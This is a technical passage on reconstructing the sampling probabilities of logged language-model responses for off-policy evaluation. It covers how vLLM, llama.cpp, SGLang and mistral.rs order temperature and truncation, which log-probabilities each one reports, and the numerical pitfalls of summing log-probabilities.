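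Published definitions of top-p disagree on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. Ji and colleagues select the kept tokens from the model's distribution before temperature is applied, then apply temperature within that set. Aboulalaâ calls temperature, then top-k, then top-p the conventional order, and notes that the order matters. A log entry that contains only "temperature 0.7, top-p 0.92" is therefore not enough to reconstruct the distribution.

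Min-p has the same problem. With m = 0.05, it keeps all five tokens in the example when applied before temperature, but only four when applied after it. Top-k doesn't have this problem because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) traces the difference to the softmax, since top-p and min-p compare probabilities, which temperature has already changed. The paper builds on top-nσ, which keeps every token whose logit lies within n standard deviations of the largest. Dividing the logits by T divides both the gaps between them and their standard deviation by T, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

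The order of the truncation rules matters too, because engines may rescale the surviving probabilities between rules. Suppose T = 1 and top-k with k = 3 has reduced the example to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15. A top-p threshold of 0.80 then keeps all three, since the first two sum to only 0.75. If the engine first rescales them to 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167, the first two sum to 0.833, and top-p keeps only those.

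Three engines document quite different orders:

| Engine | Order of operations |
|---|---|
| vLLM | allowed tokens, banned words, minimum length, logit bias, penalties, temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p |
| llama.cpp (default) | penalties, top-k, top-p, min-p, temperature |
| mistral.rs | temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, penalties |

The vLLM order comes from the description and code of its sampler. After the penalties, the code also adjusts the logits of any request with a thinking budget (a limit on the length of the model's reasoning), a step missing from the description.

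llama.cpp applies temperature last, so it corresponds to the right-hand column of the five-token example. Moving settings from one engine to another can thus change the distribution. Debian lists llama.cpp's defaults as a temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05. On the five-token example, llama.cpp keeps four tokens with these settings, and the fourth has a probability of 0.050. In vLLM's order, temperature comes first and min-p then removes the fifth token. The first three now hold 95.04% of what remains, just enough to satisfy top-p, and the fourth token has a probability of zero.

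According to its *Sampling parameters* page, mistral.rs applies penalties last, so they can't change which tokens survive truncation, and temperature doesn't magnify them. A presence penalty of 0.5 then divides a token's relative probability by exp(0.5), or 1.65. An engine that subtracts the same penalty before applying a temperature of 0.7 divides it by exp(0.5/0.7), or 2.04.

Even operations that act on a single token can give different results depending on their order. Suppose a token has a logit of 2, a bias of 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.5. vLLM adds the bias first, which gives (2 + 1) / 1.5 = 2. Applying the penalty first would give 2 / 1.5 + 1 ≈ 2.33.

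Transformers and SGLang have long applied temperature before truncation, as vLLM does. Transformers runs its operations in the order they are listed, and that order determines the distribution. Raschka also warns that the order differs across libraries, especially when an operator combines repetition penalties with both top-k and top-p. It is safest to read the sampling code of the exact version that served the responses.

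### Settings inherited from defaults

A log of users' requests may not contain the sampling settings the engine used. Many models come with a `generation_config.json` file, which holds the developer's recommended sampling settings. By default, SGLang takes temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p from this file when a request doesn't specify them. If the file doesn't specify them either, SGLang uses a temperature of 1 and no truncation. An operator can choose fixed defaults instead by starting the server with `--sampling-defaults openai`.

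Suppose the file sets a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.92, and the request sets neither. The engine uses the file's values, but someone reading only the request log could reasonably assume that it sampled from the model's unmodified distribution. They would then give the first token of the example a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.645. A request that sets only the temperature has the same problem, because it still inherits top-p from the file. Similarly, llama.cpp's built-in defaults apply three kinds of truncation even when the operator sets nothing.

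One setting can also override another. According to Debian's manual page, llama.cpp ignores top-k and top-p if the operator turns on Mirostat, an alternative sampling method. The operator can also change the order of llama.cpp's sampling steps with `--samplers`. In SGLang, a request can supply its own code for altering the logits. The log should therefore include the settings after the engine has filled in every default, along with the engine's version and any custom code.

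Some samplers choose their settings at random. Dia's method, which generates responses for reinforcement learning, draws a truncation strength for each response from eleven options: ten finite strengths and one that turns truncation off. It then adjusts the cut-off at each step according to how spread out the model's distribution is. If the log records which option the sampler drew, the developer can use the response's probability under that option, and the inverse propensity estimator remains unbiased if every option can produce every response that the target policy can. Without that record, the propensity is the average of the response's probabilities under all eleven options, weighted by how likely the sampler was to choose each one at the time.

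### Grammar masks and valid responses

A grammar mask permits only tokens that can still lead to a valid response. Responses sampled with the mask generally don't follow the model's own distribution restricted to valid responses, because the mask doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish validly after each permitted token.

Suppose the grammar permits only two responses, "No" and "Not applicable". The model starts with "Not" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.4. After "Not", it gives "applicable" a probability of only 0.05, because most of the probability goes to "sure". It always stops after "Not applicable", and it stops after "No" with probability 0.75.

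The mask permits both first tokens, so it doesn't change their probabilities. It then forces the only valid continuation of each. The engine therefore produces "Not applicable" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4.

Without a mask, the model would write "Not applicable" with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and "No" with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Conditioning on a valid response divides both by their total of 0.33, which gives 0.09 and 0.91. Conditioning therefore favours "No", while masking favours "Not applicable".

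In symbols, with Kₜ as the probability of the permitted tokens at step t, and Z as the total probability of all valid responses, both at T = 1 and without other changes:

step-by-step masking: μ(y | x) = p(y | x) / (K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L)

conditioning on validity: μ(y | x) = p(y | x) / Z

The product of the Kₜ depends on the response, whereas Z is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example, the product is 0.05 for "Not applicable" and 0.75 for "No". The two formulas agree only if the product is the same for every valid response.

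The right formula depends on how the service enforced the grammar. If it masked tokens during generation, the developer needs the set of permitted tokens at every step, which requires replaying the grammar along the response. If it generated freely and redrew until a response passed, the developer needs Z, the probability that one draw is valid. Z is the same quantity as 1 − b for the filters discussed earlier, and the developer can estimate it as the fraction of unmasked drafts that are valid.

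Top-k, top-p and min-p all truncate the distribution at each token. A response sampled this way therefore needs a separate correction at each token for the probability mass kept, and a single constant per prompt cannot replace these corrections.

### Speculative decoding

Many engines generate text faster with *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. With the exact version of this method, the developer can ignore the draft model when computing a propensity.

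Let d(v) be the draft model's probability of token v, and μ(v) the large model's probability after all the operations above. The engine accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, μ(v) / d(v)). If it rejects the proposal, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, μ(v) − d(v)). Let R be the overall probability of rejection. The differences max(0, μ(v) − d(v)) also add up to R, because both distributions add up to one. The probability that the engine outputs v is therefore

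d(v) × min(1, μ(v) / d(v)) + R × max(0, μ(v) − d(v)) / R

= min(d(v), μ(v)) + max(0, μ(v) − d(v)) = μ(v)

Suppose μ is 0.645, 0.240 and 0.115, as in the temperature-first example, and the draft model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. When the draft model proposes the first token, the engine accepts it with probability 0.645/0.80 ≈ 0.81, so accepted proposals of that token make up 0.645 of all draws. The engine always accepts the other two, which contribute 0.10 each. The remaining 0.155 of draws are replacements, with 0.140 going to the second token and 0.015 to the third. The totals are again 0.645, 0.240 and 0.115.

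The proof requires μ to be the distribution the engine would have used without a draft model. If the engine applies penalties to the large model's output, it has to include the accepted draft tokens in the text so far. vLLM's sampler does this for the extra token that follows a fully accepted run by adding the draft tokens to the response before computing the penalties.

Relaxed acceptance rules gain more speed by accepting tokens that the exact rule would sometimes reject. Suppose an engine accepts any proposal to which the large model gives a probability of at least 0.10. In the example, all three tokens pass every time, so the output follows the draft model and the first token has a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.645. More generally, if the engine accepts v with probability a(v) and draws replacements from a distribution ρ, the probability of v is

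d(v) × a(v) + ρ(v) × [1 − Σ d(u) × a(u)], summing over all tokens u

This is the correct factor in the propensity for the first token of each check. Later positions are harder because the engine may have reached the same text either by accepting a run of proposals or by rejecting one and starting a new check. For those positions, the log must also record where each check began, which proposals the engine accepted, and the draft model's probabilities.

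## Reading the log-probabilities that engines and APIs report

Serving engines and APIs can return a log-probability for each token they generate, usually in a field called `logprobs`, but the field's name doesn't specify which distribution the value comes from. A *raw* log-probability comes from the model's softmax output p, before temperature, penalties and truncation. A *processed* log-probability comes from μ, the distribution the engine drew the token from, and is the value needed to compute a response propensity. Some software reports a value from an intermediate distribution, for example one with temperature applied but not truncation.

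In the five-token example from the previous section, the model's raw probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. A temperature of 0.7 raises the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.614, and top-p truncation at 0.92 then raises it to 0.645. Any of these three values could appear in a log, and all look equally plausible.

### What serving engines return

vLLM's reporting has changed several times. Its original sampler, V0, computed log-probabilities after penalties, temperature and truncation, as the code of vLLM's old sampler shows. There was one exception. When V0 used FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines, it left top-k and top-p to the library and computed the log-probabilities without them. Two servers could therefore report different numbers for the same token and the same request.

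The V1 engine, which vLLM announced in January 2025, returns raw values by default. As of September 2026, vLLM's user guide lists four modes for the `--logprobs-mode` flag: `raw_logprobs`, `processed_logprobs`, `raw_logits` and `processed_logits`. Processed values now reflect every processing step, including top-k and top-p. If an operator moved from V0 to V1 without setting the flag, their logs switch from processed to raw values at that point.

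The meaning of "processed" has also changed within V1. Processed values included penalties but not temperature until pull request 22387, from August 2025, moved the calculation to after temperature and truncation. The change reached users in version 0.10.2 that September. Before then, the developers of prime-rl, a reinforcement learning framework, had written their own sampler to get values that included temperature, according to the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*.

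The same developers suspected the new definition when their training results got worse after the upgrade. They moved the calculation back to just after temperature, but the results stayed the same. The cause was a fault in how their trainer loaded saved models. Their test provides little evidence about whether the two definitions are interchangeable, because the definitions coincide when truncation is off. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) lists no truncation as the default in prime-rl in its survey of training software.

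Processed values are still wrong for greedy decoding. A greedy response has a propensity of 1, so each of its tokens should have a log-probability of 0. But as of June 2026, vLLM's sampler replaces a temperature of 0 with 1 when it computes the values. In the example, the reported value would correspond to a probability of 0.50, even though greedy decoding always picks that token. A developer has to set these log-probabilities to 0 by hand.

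Clients can also request the log-probabilities of particular tokens from vLLM. An older version of vLLM's V1 sampler computed these from logits it had already modified, even when the server was in raw mode. A log from such a server may therefore mix raw and processed values if it combines both kinds of request. The June 2026 version uses the selected mode for these tokens too.

SGLang has the opposite default to vLLM. According to SGLang's documentation of December 3, 2026, the engine returns "post-sampling values" unless the operator sets the environment variable `SGLANG_RETURN_ORIGINAL_LOGPROB`, which makes it return values from before temperature is applied. The documentation does not specify whether the default values include top-k and top-p. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `output_logits` gives the model's unmodified scores and `output_scores` gives the scores after all processing.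 Both cover the whole vocabulary, and the developer has to apply the softmax to get probabilities.

The table shows what each would report for the first token of the example.

| Software and setting | Steps included | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM V0 | all | 0.645 |
| vLLM V0 with FlashInfer sampling | all except top-k and top-p | 0.614 |
| vLLM V1, default | none | 0.50 |
| vLLM V1, processed, before 0.10.2 | penalties, but not temperature or truncation | 0.50 |
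| vLLM V1, processed, since 0.10.2 | all | 0.645 |
| SGLang, default, December 2026 | temperature, perhaps truncation | 0.614 or 0.645 |
| Transformers, `output_scores` | all | 0.645 |

In both vLLM and SGLang, the operator chooses between raw and processed values when starting the server. The choice doesn't appear in individual requests, so the operator has to log it separately.

### Closed APIs

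Closed APIs limit the log-probabilities they return. In 2025, OpenAI's chat API listed at most 20 alternatives per token and returned no log-probabilities for its o-series reasoning models. Google's Gemini API returned them for only some models, and Anthropic's API returned none. Landesberg and Narayan found that these companies didn't offer re-scoring for their chat models either, so a developer couldn't compute the propensity of a logged response from a model that returned no log-probabilities.

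If an API returns log-probabilities, a developer can find out which kind they are with a few test requests. The first test is to send the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and compare the log-probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. The gap between raw values is the same at both temperatures. If the API applies temperature before computing the values, the gap doubles at 0.5. For tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 at temperature 1, it grows from 0.69 to 1.39 nats.

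The second test sets the temperature to 1 and top-p close to zero, which leaves only the most likely token. If the reported values include truncation, this token has a log-probability of 0. Otherwise it keeps its original value, −0.69 in the example. The test works only if the first token of the response is uncertain, because a token with a probability near 1 has a log-probability near 0 either way. Services can change their software without notice, so the result holds only for the period of the test.

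### How raw values hide a difference between policies

Suppose a developer has logs from a model served with top-p and wants to know how the same model would do without truncation. Both policies use a temperature of 1. At each step, the serving policy's probability of a kept token v is p(v) / K, where K is the kept mass, and the target policy's probability is p(v). The correct ratio is

π(v) / μ(v) = p(v) / [p(v) / K] = K

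The importance weight of a response is therefore the product of its kept masses. If the log holds raw values, the developer divides p(v) by p(v) and gets a weight of one for every response. The estimate is then the average feedback in the logs, so the two policies appear equally good even when one is better.

For example, suppose the kept mass is 0.97 at each of 100 steps, and a response gets feedback of 0 if it contains any token from outside the kept set and 1 otherwise. The serving policy never draws such a token, so its average feedback is 1. The target policy avoids them all with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048, so its true average feedback is also about 0.048. The inverse propensity estimator gives this value with the correct weights, which are each about 0.048, but weights computed from the raw log-probabilities give an estimate of 1.

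Common checks on the weights don't reveal the error, because the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100%, as they would be if the two policies were identical.

Wang and colleagues derive the same ratio and point out that vLLM's default values make it equal to 1. They measured an average kept mass of 0.99 for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. A 500-token response with this average kept mass has a correct weight of at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066.

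Raw values also don't reflect differences in temperature. If the serving policy in the five-token example uses a temperature of 0.7 without truncation and the target policy uses 1, the correct ratio is 0.81 for the first token and 2.7 for the last. Using raw values for both policies again gives a ratio of 1 for each of these tokens.

The same mismatch affects reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. The engine samples responses from a truncated distribution, while the trainer often computes their probabilities from the full softmax. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 7 of the 55 training pipelines that disclosed their sampling settings had an uncorrected difference in truncation or temperature between the engine and the trainer.

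Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on a model with 9 billion parameters. After ten training steps without a correction, its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. When the trainer rescaled the model's probabilities over the kept set, accuracy rose to 84.2%. Every run started from a model trained without the correction, so part of the gain may be recovery from that training.

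Processed values alone wouldn't have solved this training problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the smaller model, multiplying each token's update by the exact ratio K left 98% of the unwanted effect, because K was about 0.99 on average. Solving it required including the kept-mass correction inside the trained model's own log-probabilities. But in evaluation, the estimator requires the exact ratio.

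### Recovering processed values from a list of likely tokens

A log of raw values is still usable if it lists enough alternatives at each step. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_N be the raw probabilities of the N most likely tokens, and let U = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) be the total probability of the unlisted tokens. The method below assumes that the developer knows the settings and that the engine applied temperature first and used no biases, penalties or masks.

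The first step is to raise each listed probability to the power 1/T:

aᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T)

If the engine used top-k with k no larger than N, the list contains the whole kept set, and the kept-set formula from the previous section gives the exact processed probability:

μ(v) = aᵥ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k)

Raw log-probabilities differ from the logits by an unknown constant, whose effect cancels between the numerator and denominator. The result is still exact if the engine then applies top-p to the rescaled top-k probabilities, as vLLM does, because that step uses only the k listed tokens.

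vLLM lists up to 20 alternatives by default, which is just enough for the top-k of 20 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The operator can raise the limit to the whole vocabulary. One alternative more than k is useful, because it shows whether two tokens tie at the cut-off.

The min-p calculation is also exact if the list is long enough. The rule keeps a token if aᵢ is at least m × a₁, so the list contains the whole kept set once a_N falls below that level. With m = 0.05 and T = 0.7 in the five-token example, the cut-off in raw probability is 0.50 × 0.05^0.7, or about 0.061, so a list that includes the fifth token, whose probability is 0.03, is long enough.

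Top-p is simple to account for at a temperature of 1. The developer adds up the listed probabilities until they reach the threshold c, then divides the sampled token's probability by that total. In a sample of responses from the 9-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that the most likely token alone exceeded the threshold at 60% of positions, so the processed log-probability at those positions is 0.

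At other temperatures, top-p depends on the unlisted tokens, because the engine compares the threshold with each token's share of the total over the whole vocabulary. That total is the sum of the listed aᵢ plus an unknown tail:

A = Σ p(u)^(1/T), summing over the unlisted tokens u

The list limits how large A can be. Each term equals p(u) × p(u)^(1/T − 1). When T is below 1, the exponent 1/T − 1 is positive, and no unlisted token is more likely than the last listed one, so

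A ≤ U × p_N^(1/T − 1)

When U is smaller than p_N, U can replace p_N in this bound, because no unlisted token can have more probability than all the unlisted tokens combined.

When T is above 1, the exponent is negative and the inequality reverses, which makes the same expression a lower bound. The upper bound comes from the case where the M unlisted tokens share their probability equally, since this makes the sum of powers with an exponent below one as large as possible:

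U × p_N^(1/T − 1) ≤ A ≤ M × (U / M)^(1/T)

For T below 1, the equal-shares expression is a lower bound, but it is usually so close to zero that zero is just as useful a bound.

Suppose an API lists only the first three tokens of the example, at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, and the settings are T = 0.7 and c = 0.92. The calculation goes as follows:

- The powers aᵢ are 0.3715, 0.1380 and 0.0665, which add up to 0.5760.
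- The unlisted mass U is 0.10, so the tail A is at most 0.10 × 0.15^0.4286, or 0.0444.
- The three tokens' share of the total is at least 0.5760 / (0.5760 + 0.0444) = 0.928, which exceeds 0.92. The kept set therefore has at most three tokens.
- The first two tokens' share is at most 0.5095 / 0.5760 = 0.885, which is below 0.92. The kept set therefore has at least three.

The first token's processed probability is 0.3715 / 0.5760 = 0.645, the same as with the full distribution. The result is exact even though A is not, because A affects only which tokens the engine keeps. Once the developer knows which tokens those are, the calculation doesn't need the tail.

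If c is 0.95, the bound doesn't determine how many tokens the engine kept. The three tokens' share might be as low as 0.928, in which case the engine would have kept at least one more. The first token's processed probability then lies between 0.3715 / 0.6204 = 0.599 and 0.645, a range of 0.074 nats. With a fourth listed token, at 0.07, U is 0.03, so A is at most 0.03^(1/0.7) = 0.0067 and the three tokens' share is at least 0.952. The engine therefore kept three tokens, and the first token's processed probability is again 0.645.

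When the engine used temperature without truncation, A stays in the denominator, so the result is always a range, and its width depends strongly on T. Suppose a list of 20 tokens leaves U = 0.003, the last listed token has a probability of 0.0002, and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. At T = 0.7, A is at most 0.00008. If the listed powers add up to 0.6, the log-probability is uncertain by 0.00013 nats, or 0.065 nats over 500 similar tokens.

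At T = 1.3, A lies between 0.021 and 0.179. If the listed powers add up to 1.4, the uncertainty is 0.105 nats per token, or 53 nats over 500 tokens, which makes the propensity useless. High temperatures give far more weight to the many unlikely tokens, and a short list contains almost no information about how probability is spread among them.

OpenAI's API has offered temperature and top-p but no top-k, so its users face the harder version of the problem. Users of a closed service also don't know whether it applies temperature before or after truncation, and the previous section showed that this order can change which tokens are kept.

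### Where recovery fails

The propensity cannot be recovered if the log has no value for the sampled token. vLLM avoids this by always returning the sampled token's log-probability, so a request for N alternatives can produce N + 1 entries. It also returns the token's rank. In SGLang, a request can use `token_ids_logprob` to get log-probabilities for specific tokens, but the sampled token is not known in advance. Software that stores only the N most likely tokens can lose the sampled one.

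The missing token's raw probability can't exceed p_N, but under top-p it could be far smaller. The response's propensity then has an upper bound but no useful lower bound, so its importance weight could be very large. Min-p is an exception because it sets a minimum probability for any token the engine could have drawn.

Long responses often contain unlisted tokens. If the engine draws an unlisted token with probability 0.001 at each step, 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one. Discarding those responses biases the estimate, because their wording is unusual and users may rate them differently.

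Recovery also fails if the engine used a repetition penalty, because the penalty's effect depends on where zero lies on the logit scale, and log-probabilities don't contain this information (see the previous section).

vLLM's `raw_logits` mode solves this, because it returns the logits themselves. Frequency and presence penalties don't need it. They subtract a fixed amount from a token's logit, and the developer can work out the amount from the token ids, so the unknown constant still cancels.

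However, any penalty can change which tokens belong in the kept set. If k is 3 and the log lists four tokens, a penalty that pushes two of them far down may let an unlisted token into the top three. When the adjustments only lower scores, the developer can be certain of the kept set if at least k listed tokens, after their penalties, still score higher than the last listed token did before its penalty. This check doesn't work with a positive logit bias, which can lift an unlisted token into the kept set. The developer then needs the raw values of all the tokens with a bias.

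Grammar masks can make the list useless. If the grammar requires a digit where the model gives words much higher probability, the 20 most likely tokens may include no digits. The engine divides by the total probability of the permitted tokens, which can't be computed from a list that contains none of them. An operator who expects to use masks should therefore log processed values from the start, or request the raw values of every permitted token at each step.

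## Adding up over a long response: underflow, rounding and length

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. For a long response, the product is too small for a computer to store. Adding the logarithms works if the number format has enough digits, but an error that is negligible in one token can still accumulate over thousands of tokens until it dominates the importance weight.

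### Where multiplication fails

Computers store a real number as a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent, so every format has a smallest positive number. Results well below it become zero, which is called underflow. The table takes the limits for four common formats from *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019). The last column gives the length at which a response's probability falls below the limit if its tokens' log-probabilities average −0.5 nats.

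| Format | Significant binary digits | Smallest positive number | Its logarithm | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | −16.6 | 34 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 9.18 × 10⁻⁴¹ | −92.2 | 185 |
| float32 | 24 | 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | −103.3 | 207 |
| float64 | 53 | 4.94 × 10⁻³²⁴ | −744.4 | 1,489 |

A float32 product therefore reaches zero after about 207 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, and a float64 product after about 1,490. The exact point depends on the tokens, because once the product equals the smallest positive number, rounding keeps it there until the first token with a probability of 0.5 or less turns it into zero. Some processors save time by treating the smallest numbers as zero. In float32 the limit is then 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, and the product for the same response falls below it after 175 tokens.

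The effect of underflow on the importance weight depends on which product becomes zero. If both products are zero, the weight is 0/0, which software reports as "not a number". If only the serving policy's product is zero, the weight is infinite. A developer will probably notice either result. But if only the target policy's product is zero, the weight is zero, which looks like a legitimate value. For example, log-propensities of −103 for the serving policy and −104.5 for the target policy should give a weight of exp(−1.5), or 0.22. In float32 the target policy's product is zero, so the record drops out of the estimate without any warning.

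### The calculation in logarithms

Working in logarithms avoids all of this, because neither propensity ever has to exist as an ordinary number:

```
log_prob(z, v):            # z: processed logits in float32 or float64,
    m = max(z)             #    minus infinity outside the kept set
    return (z[v] - m) - log(sum(exp(z - m)))

for each logged response i:
    d[i] = 0               # float64
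    for each sampled token v, including any end token:
        d[i] += log_prob(z_target, v) - log_prob(z_serving, v)

weight[i] = exp(d[i])

M = max(d)                 # only for weights that must sum to one
normalized[i] = exp(d[i] - M) / sum(exp(d - M))
```

If the log already holds processed log-probabilities for the serving policy, they replace the second call to `log_prob`.

The function subtracts the largest logit because exponentials can also overflow. In float32, exp(x) is too large to store once x exceeds 88.7, so the exponentials of logits 102, 101 and 100 would all overflow. Subtracting 102 changes the logits to 0, −1 and −2, whose exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. These sum to 1.503, so the first token has a log-probability of −ln 1.503 = −0.408 and a probability of 0.67, as with the logits of 2, 1 and 0 in the first section. After the shift, the largest exponential is always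 1, so any term that underflows is too small to affect the sum. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) reports that all the major deep-learning frameworks compute the softmax with this shift.

Even so, computing the softmax first and then taking its logarithm is a mistake. A token whose logit is 110 below the largest has a float32 probability of zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity, while `log_prob` returns about −110. A serving engine would practically never draw such a token, but the target policy can easily assign a logit that far below its largest to a token that the serving policy drew. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 11 between the original logits becomes a gap of 110.

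The number format also matters inside the function. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.997, the function adds an exponential of 1 for that token to about 0.003 for all the others. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so 1.003 rounds to 1 and the token's log-probability becomes 0 instead of −0.003. A thousand such tokens make the log-propensity 3 nats too high, which multiplies the propensity by about 20. In float32, the same rounding changes the log-probability by at most 0.00000006 nats per token. Blanchard and colleagues avoid even this small error by using `log1p`, a standard function that computes ln(1 + s) accurately for small s.

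The last two lines of the procedure are for a common variant of the estimator that divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. This limits the influence of extreme records but adds a bias that shrinks as the number of records grows. Suppose three responses have log-ratios of −110, −111 and −115. In float32 all three weights are zero, so dividing by their sum gives 0/0. Subtracting the largest log-ratio from each one first gives 0, −1 and −5. The exponentials are then 1, 0.368 and 0.007, and the normalized weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. This shift, usually called the log-sum-exp trick, multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, so it affects only the rounding.

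### Small terms lost from a running sum

Adding log-probabilities in a 16-bit format can still produce large rounding errors, because the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In bfloat16, the gap is 0.5 between 64 and 128, and 1 between 128 and 256.

Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.5 and the software keeps the running total in bfloat16. The total is exact for the first 256 tokens, which bring it to −128. The next token should bring it to −128.5, but bfloat16 cannot represent that number, which is halfway between its neighbours −128 and −129. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is even, which is −128. The same rounding happens at every later token, so after 10,000 tokens the computed total is still −128, while the true total is −5,000.

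Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026), in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, call this stagnation. A term vanishes when it is smaller than half the gap at the current total. Real log-probabilities vary, so a real total would not stop for good at −128. A step of −0.3 would vanish there, but a step of −0.7 would count as −1. Many tokens in a typical response have probabilities close to 1, though, and their steps all vanish. Beyond −256 the gap is 2, so adding any token with a probability above 0.37 leaves the total unchanged. Because log-probabilities are never positive, every lost term leaves the total too close to zero, so the computed propensity comes out too high.

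If each token adds −0.5, a float16 total stops changing at −1,024, after 2,048 tokens. A float32 total would stop changing only after about 17 million tokens, but it accumulates rounding errors before then. Over 10,000 such tokens, these errors add up to at most 1.1 nats, or less than 0.01 if they are random in direction, as they usually are. Float64 makes even the worst case negligible and adds very little computation, since the sum has only one term per token. Mikaitis and Woolfenden also list compensated summation, which carries each rounding error into later additions, for cases where higher precision isn't available.

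Subtracting the two policies' log-probabilities at each token, as the procedure does, also helps because it keeps the running total small. Suppose we instead kept a separate total for each policy and subtracted them at the end, with −500 for the serving policy and −499.3 for the target policy. The correct weight is exp(0.7), or about 2. But bfloat16 values near −500 are 2 apart, so both totals round to −500 and the computed weight is 1.

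The stored log-probabilities also need enough precision. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that float16 has eight times the precision of bfloat16 but a much narrower range. For a log-probability between −1 and −2, rounding can change the value by up to about 0.004 nats in bfloat16 and 0.0005 in float16, so neither format is a good choice for storing log-probabilities that will later be summed.

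### Limits on the log-ratio

Code borrowed from training libraries may not return the weight it appears to compute. The *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) in verl, a reinforcement learning framework, adds up a response's log-ratios, as in the procedure above. Before exponentiating, it replaces any total above 20 with 20 and any total below −20 with −20. This *clamp* keeps every weight between about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4.9 × 10⁸. xtuner, another training library, applies the same limits.

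The clamp prevents overflow, but it also changes the estimate. A log-ratio of 30 corresponds to a weight of about 10¹³, and the clamp reduces it to exp(20), which is 22,000 times smaller. With correct propensities, the upper clamp should almost never take effect. Weights average at most 1 over the serving policy's responses, so for any C, at most one response in C can have a weight of C or more. For exp(20), that is one in 485 million. If the upper clamp takes effect in a log of a million conversations, the propensities are very probably wrong.

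The lower limit comes into play much more often. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches it if the target policy's log-probabilities are lower by an average of 0.02 nats. Raising such a weight to 2 × 10⁻⁹ adds almost nothing to a plain average. It can ruin normalized weights, however. The three log-ratios of −110, −111 and −115 all become −20, and each response gets a weight of one third instead of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The reweighting has disappeared, and the estimate is simply the average feedback in the logs. (verl's own optional normalization has a safeguard that leaves weights alone when their average is below 10⁻⁸.)

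verl then applies a second limit, which caps the weight itself, by default at 2. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents this as a separate step. In the earlier example, the serving policy gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target policy gives each 0.5, so B's correct weight is 2.5. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns none, the true value is 0.5, but the cap reduces the estimate to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Qi and colleagues describe caps of this kind as accepting a small bias in return for much lower variance. That can be sensible in training, where one enormous weight can destabilize the model. For evaluation, a developer should at least compute the estimate from the uncapped weights too, to show the cap's effect.

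### What a tiny propensity means

The log-propensity of a response falls roughly in proportion to its length. At an average of −0.5 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a log-propensity of −50 and a propensity of about 2 × 10⁻²². At 1,000 tokens, the propensity is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Such values are normal because almost any long text the serving policy could have produced was this improbable in advance, just as any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

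A response's propensity therefore doesn't measure its quality. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give the single word "Paris" with probability 0.8, while a careful explanation of 400 tokens might have a propensity of 10⁻⁸⁷ and be the better answer. A stock refusal that the model repeats word for word may have a propensity near 1 without being a good response.

The importance weight removes most of this effect. Both policies' log-propensities fall as the response gets longer, and only their difference enters the weight.

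### Why the per-token average is not a propensity

Because raw propensities are so small, many tools report a per-token average instead. Dividing the log-propensity by L and exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

g(y) = exp[(1/L) × ln μ(y | x)] = μ(y | x)^(1/L)

The reciprocal of the geometric mean is the *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. The geometric mean is convenient for comparing texts of different lengths, but it isn't the probability of a response. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with one token and B with ten, and the serving policy produces them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The geometric means are 0.8 and 0.2^(1/10) = 0.85, which add up to 1.65 and make B appear more likely than A.

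Weights built from geometric means give a biased estimate. Let the target policy give each response with probability 0.5, and let only B earn a reward, of 1:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1 | 10 |
| Correct weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Weight from geometric means | 0.625 | 2.5^(1/10) = 1.096 |

The target policy's true value is 0.5. The correct weights give 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, while the geometric weights give 0.2 × 1.096 = 0.22. Dividing by the average geometric weight, 0.72, only raises this to 0.30. As responses get longer, the geometric weights approach 1 and the estimate approaches the unweighted average in the logs, which is 0.2 here.

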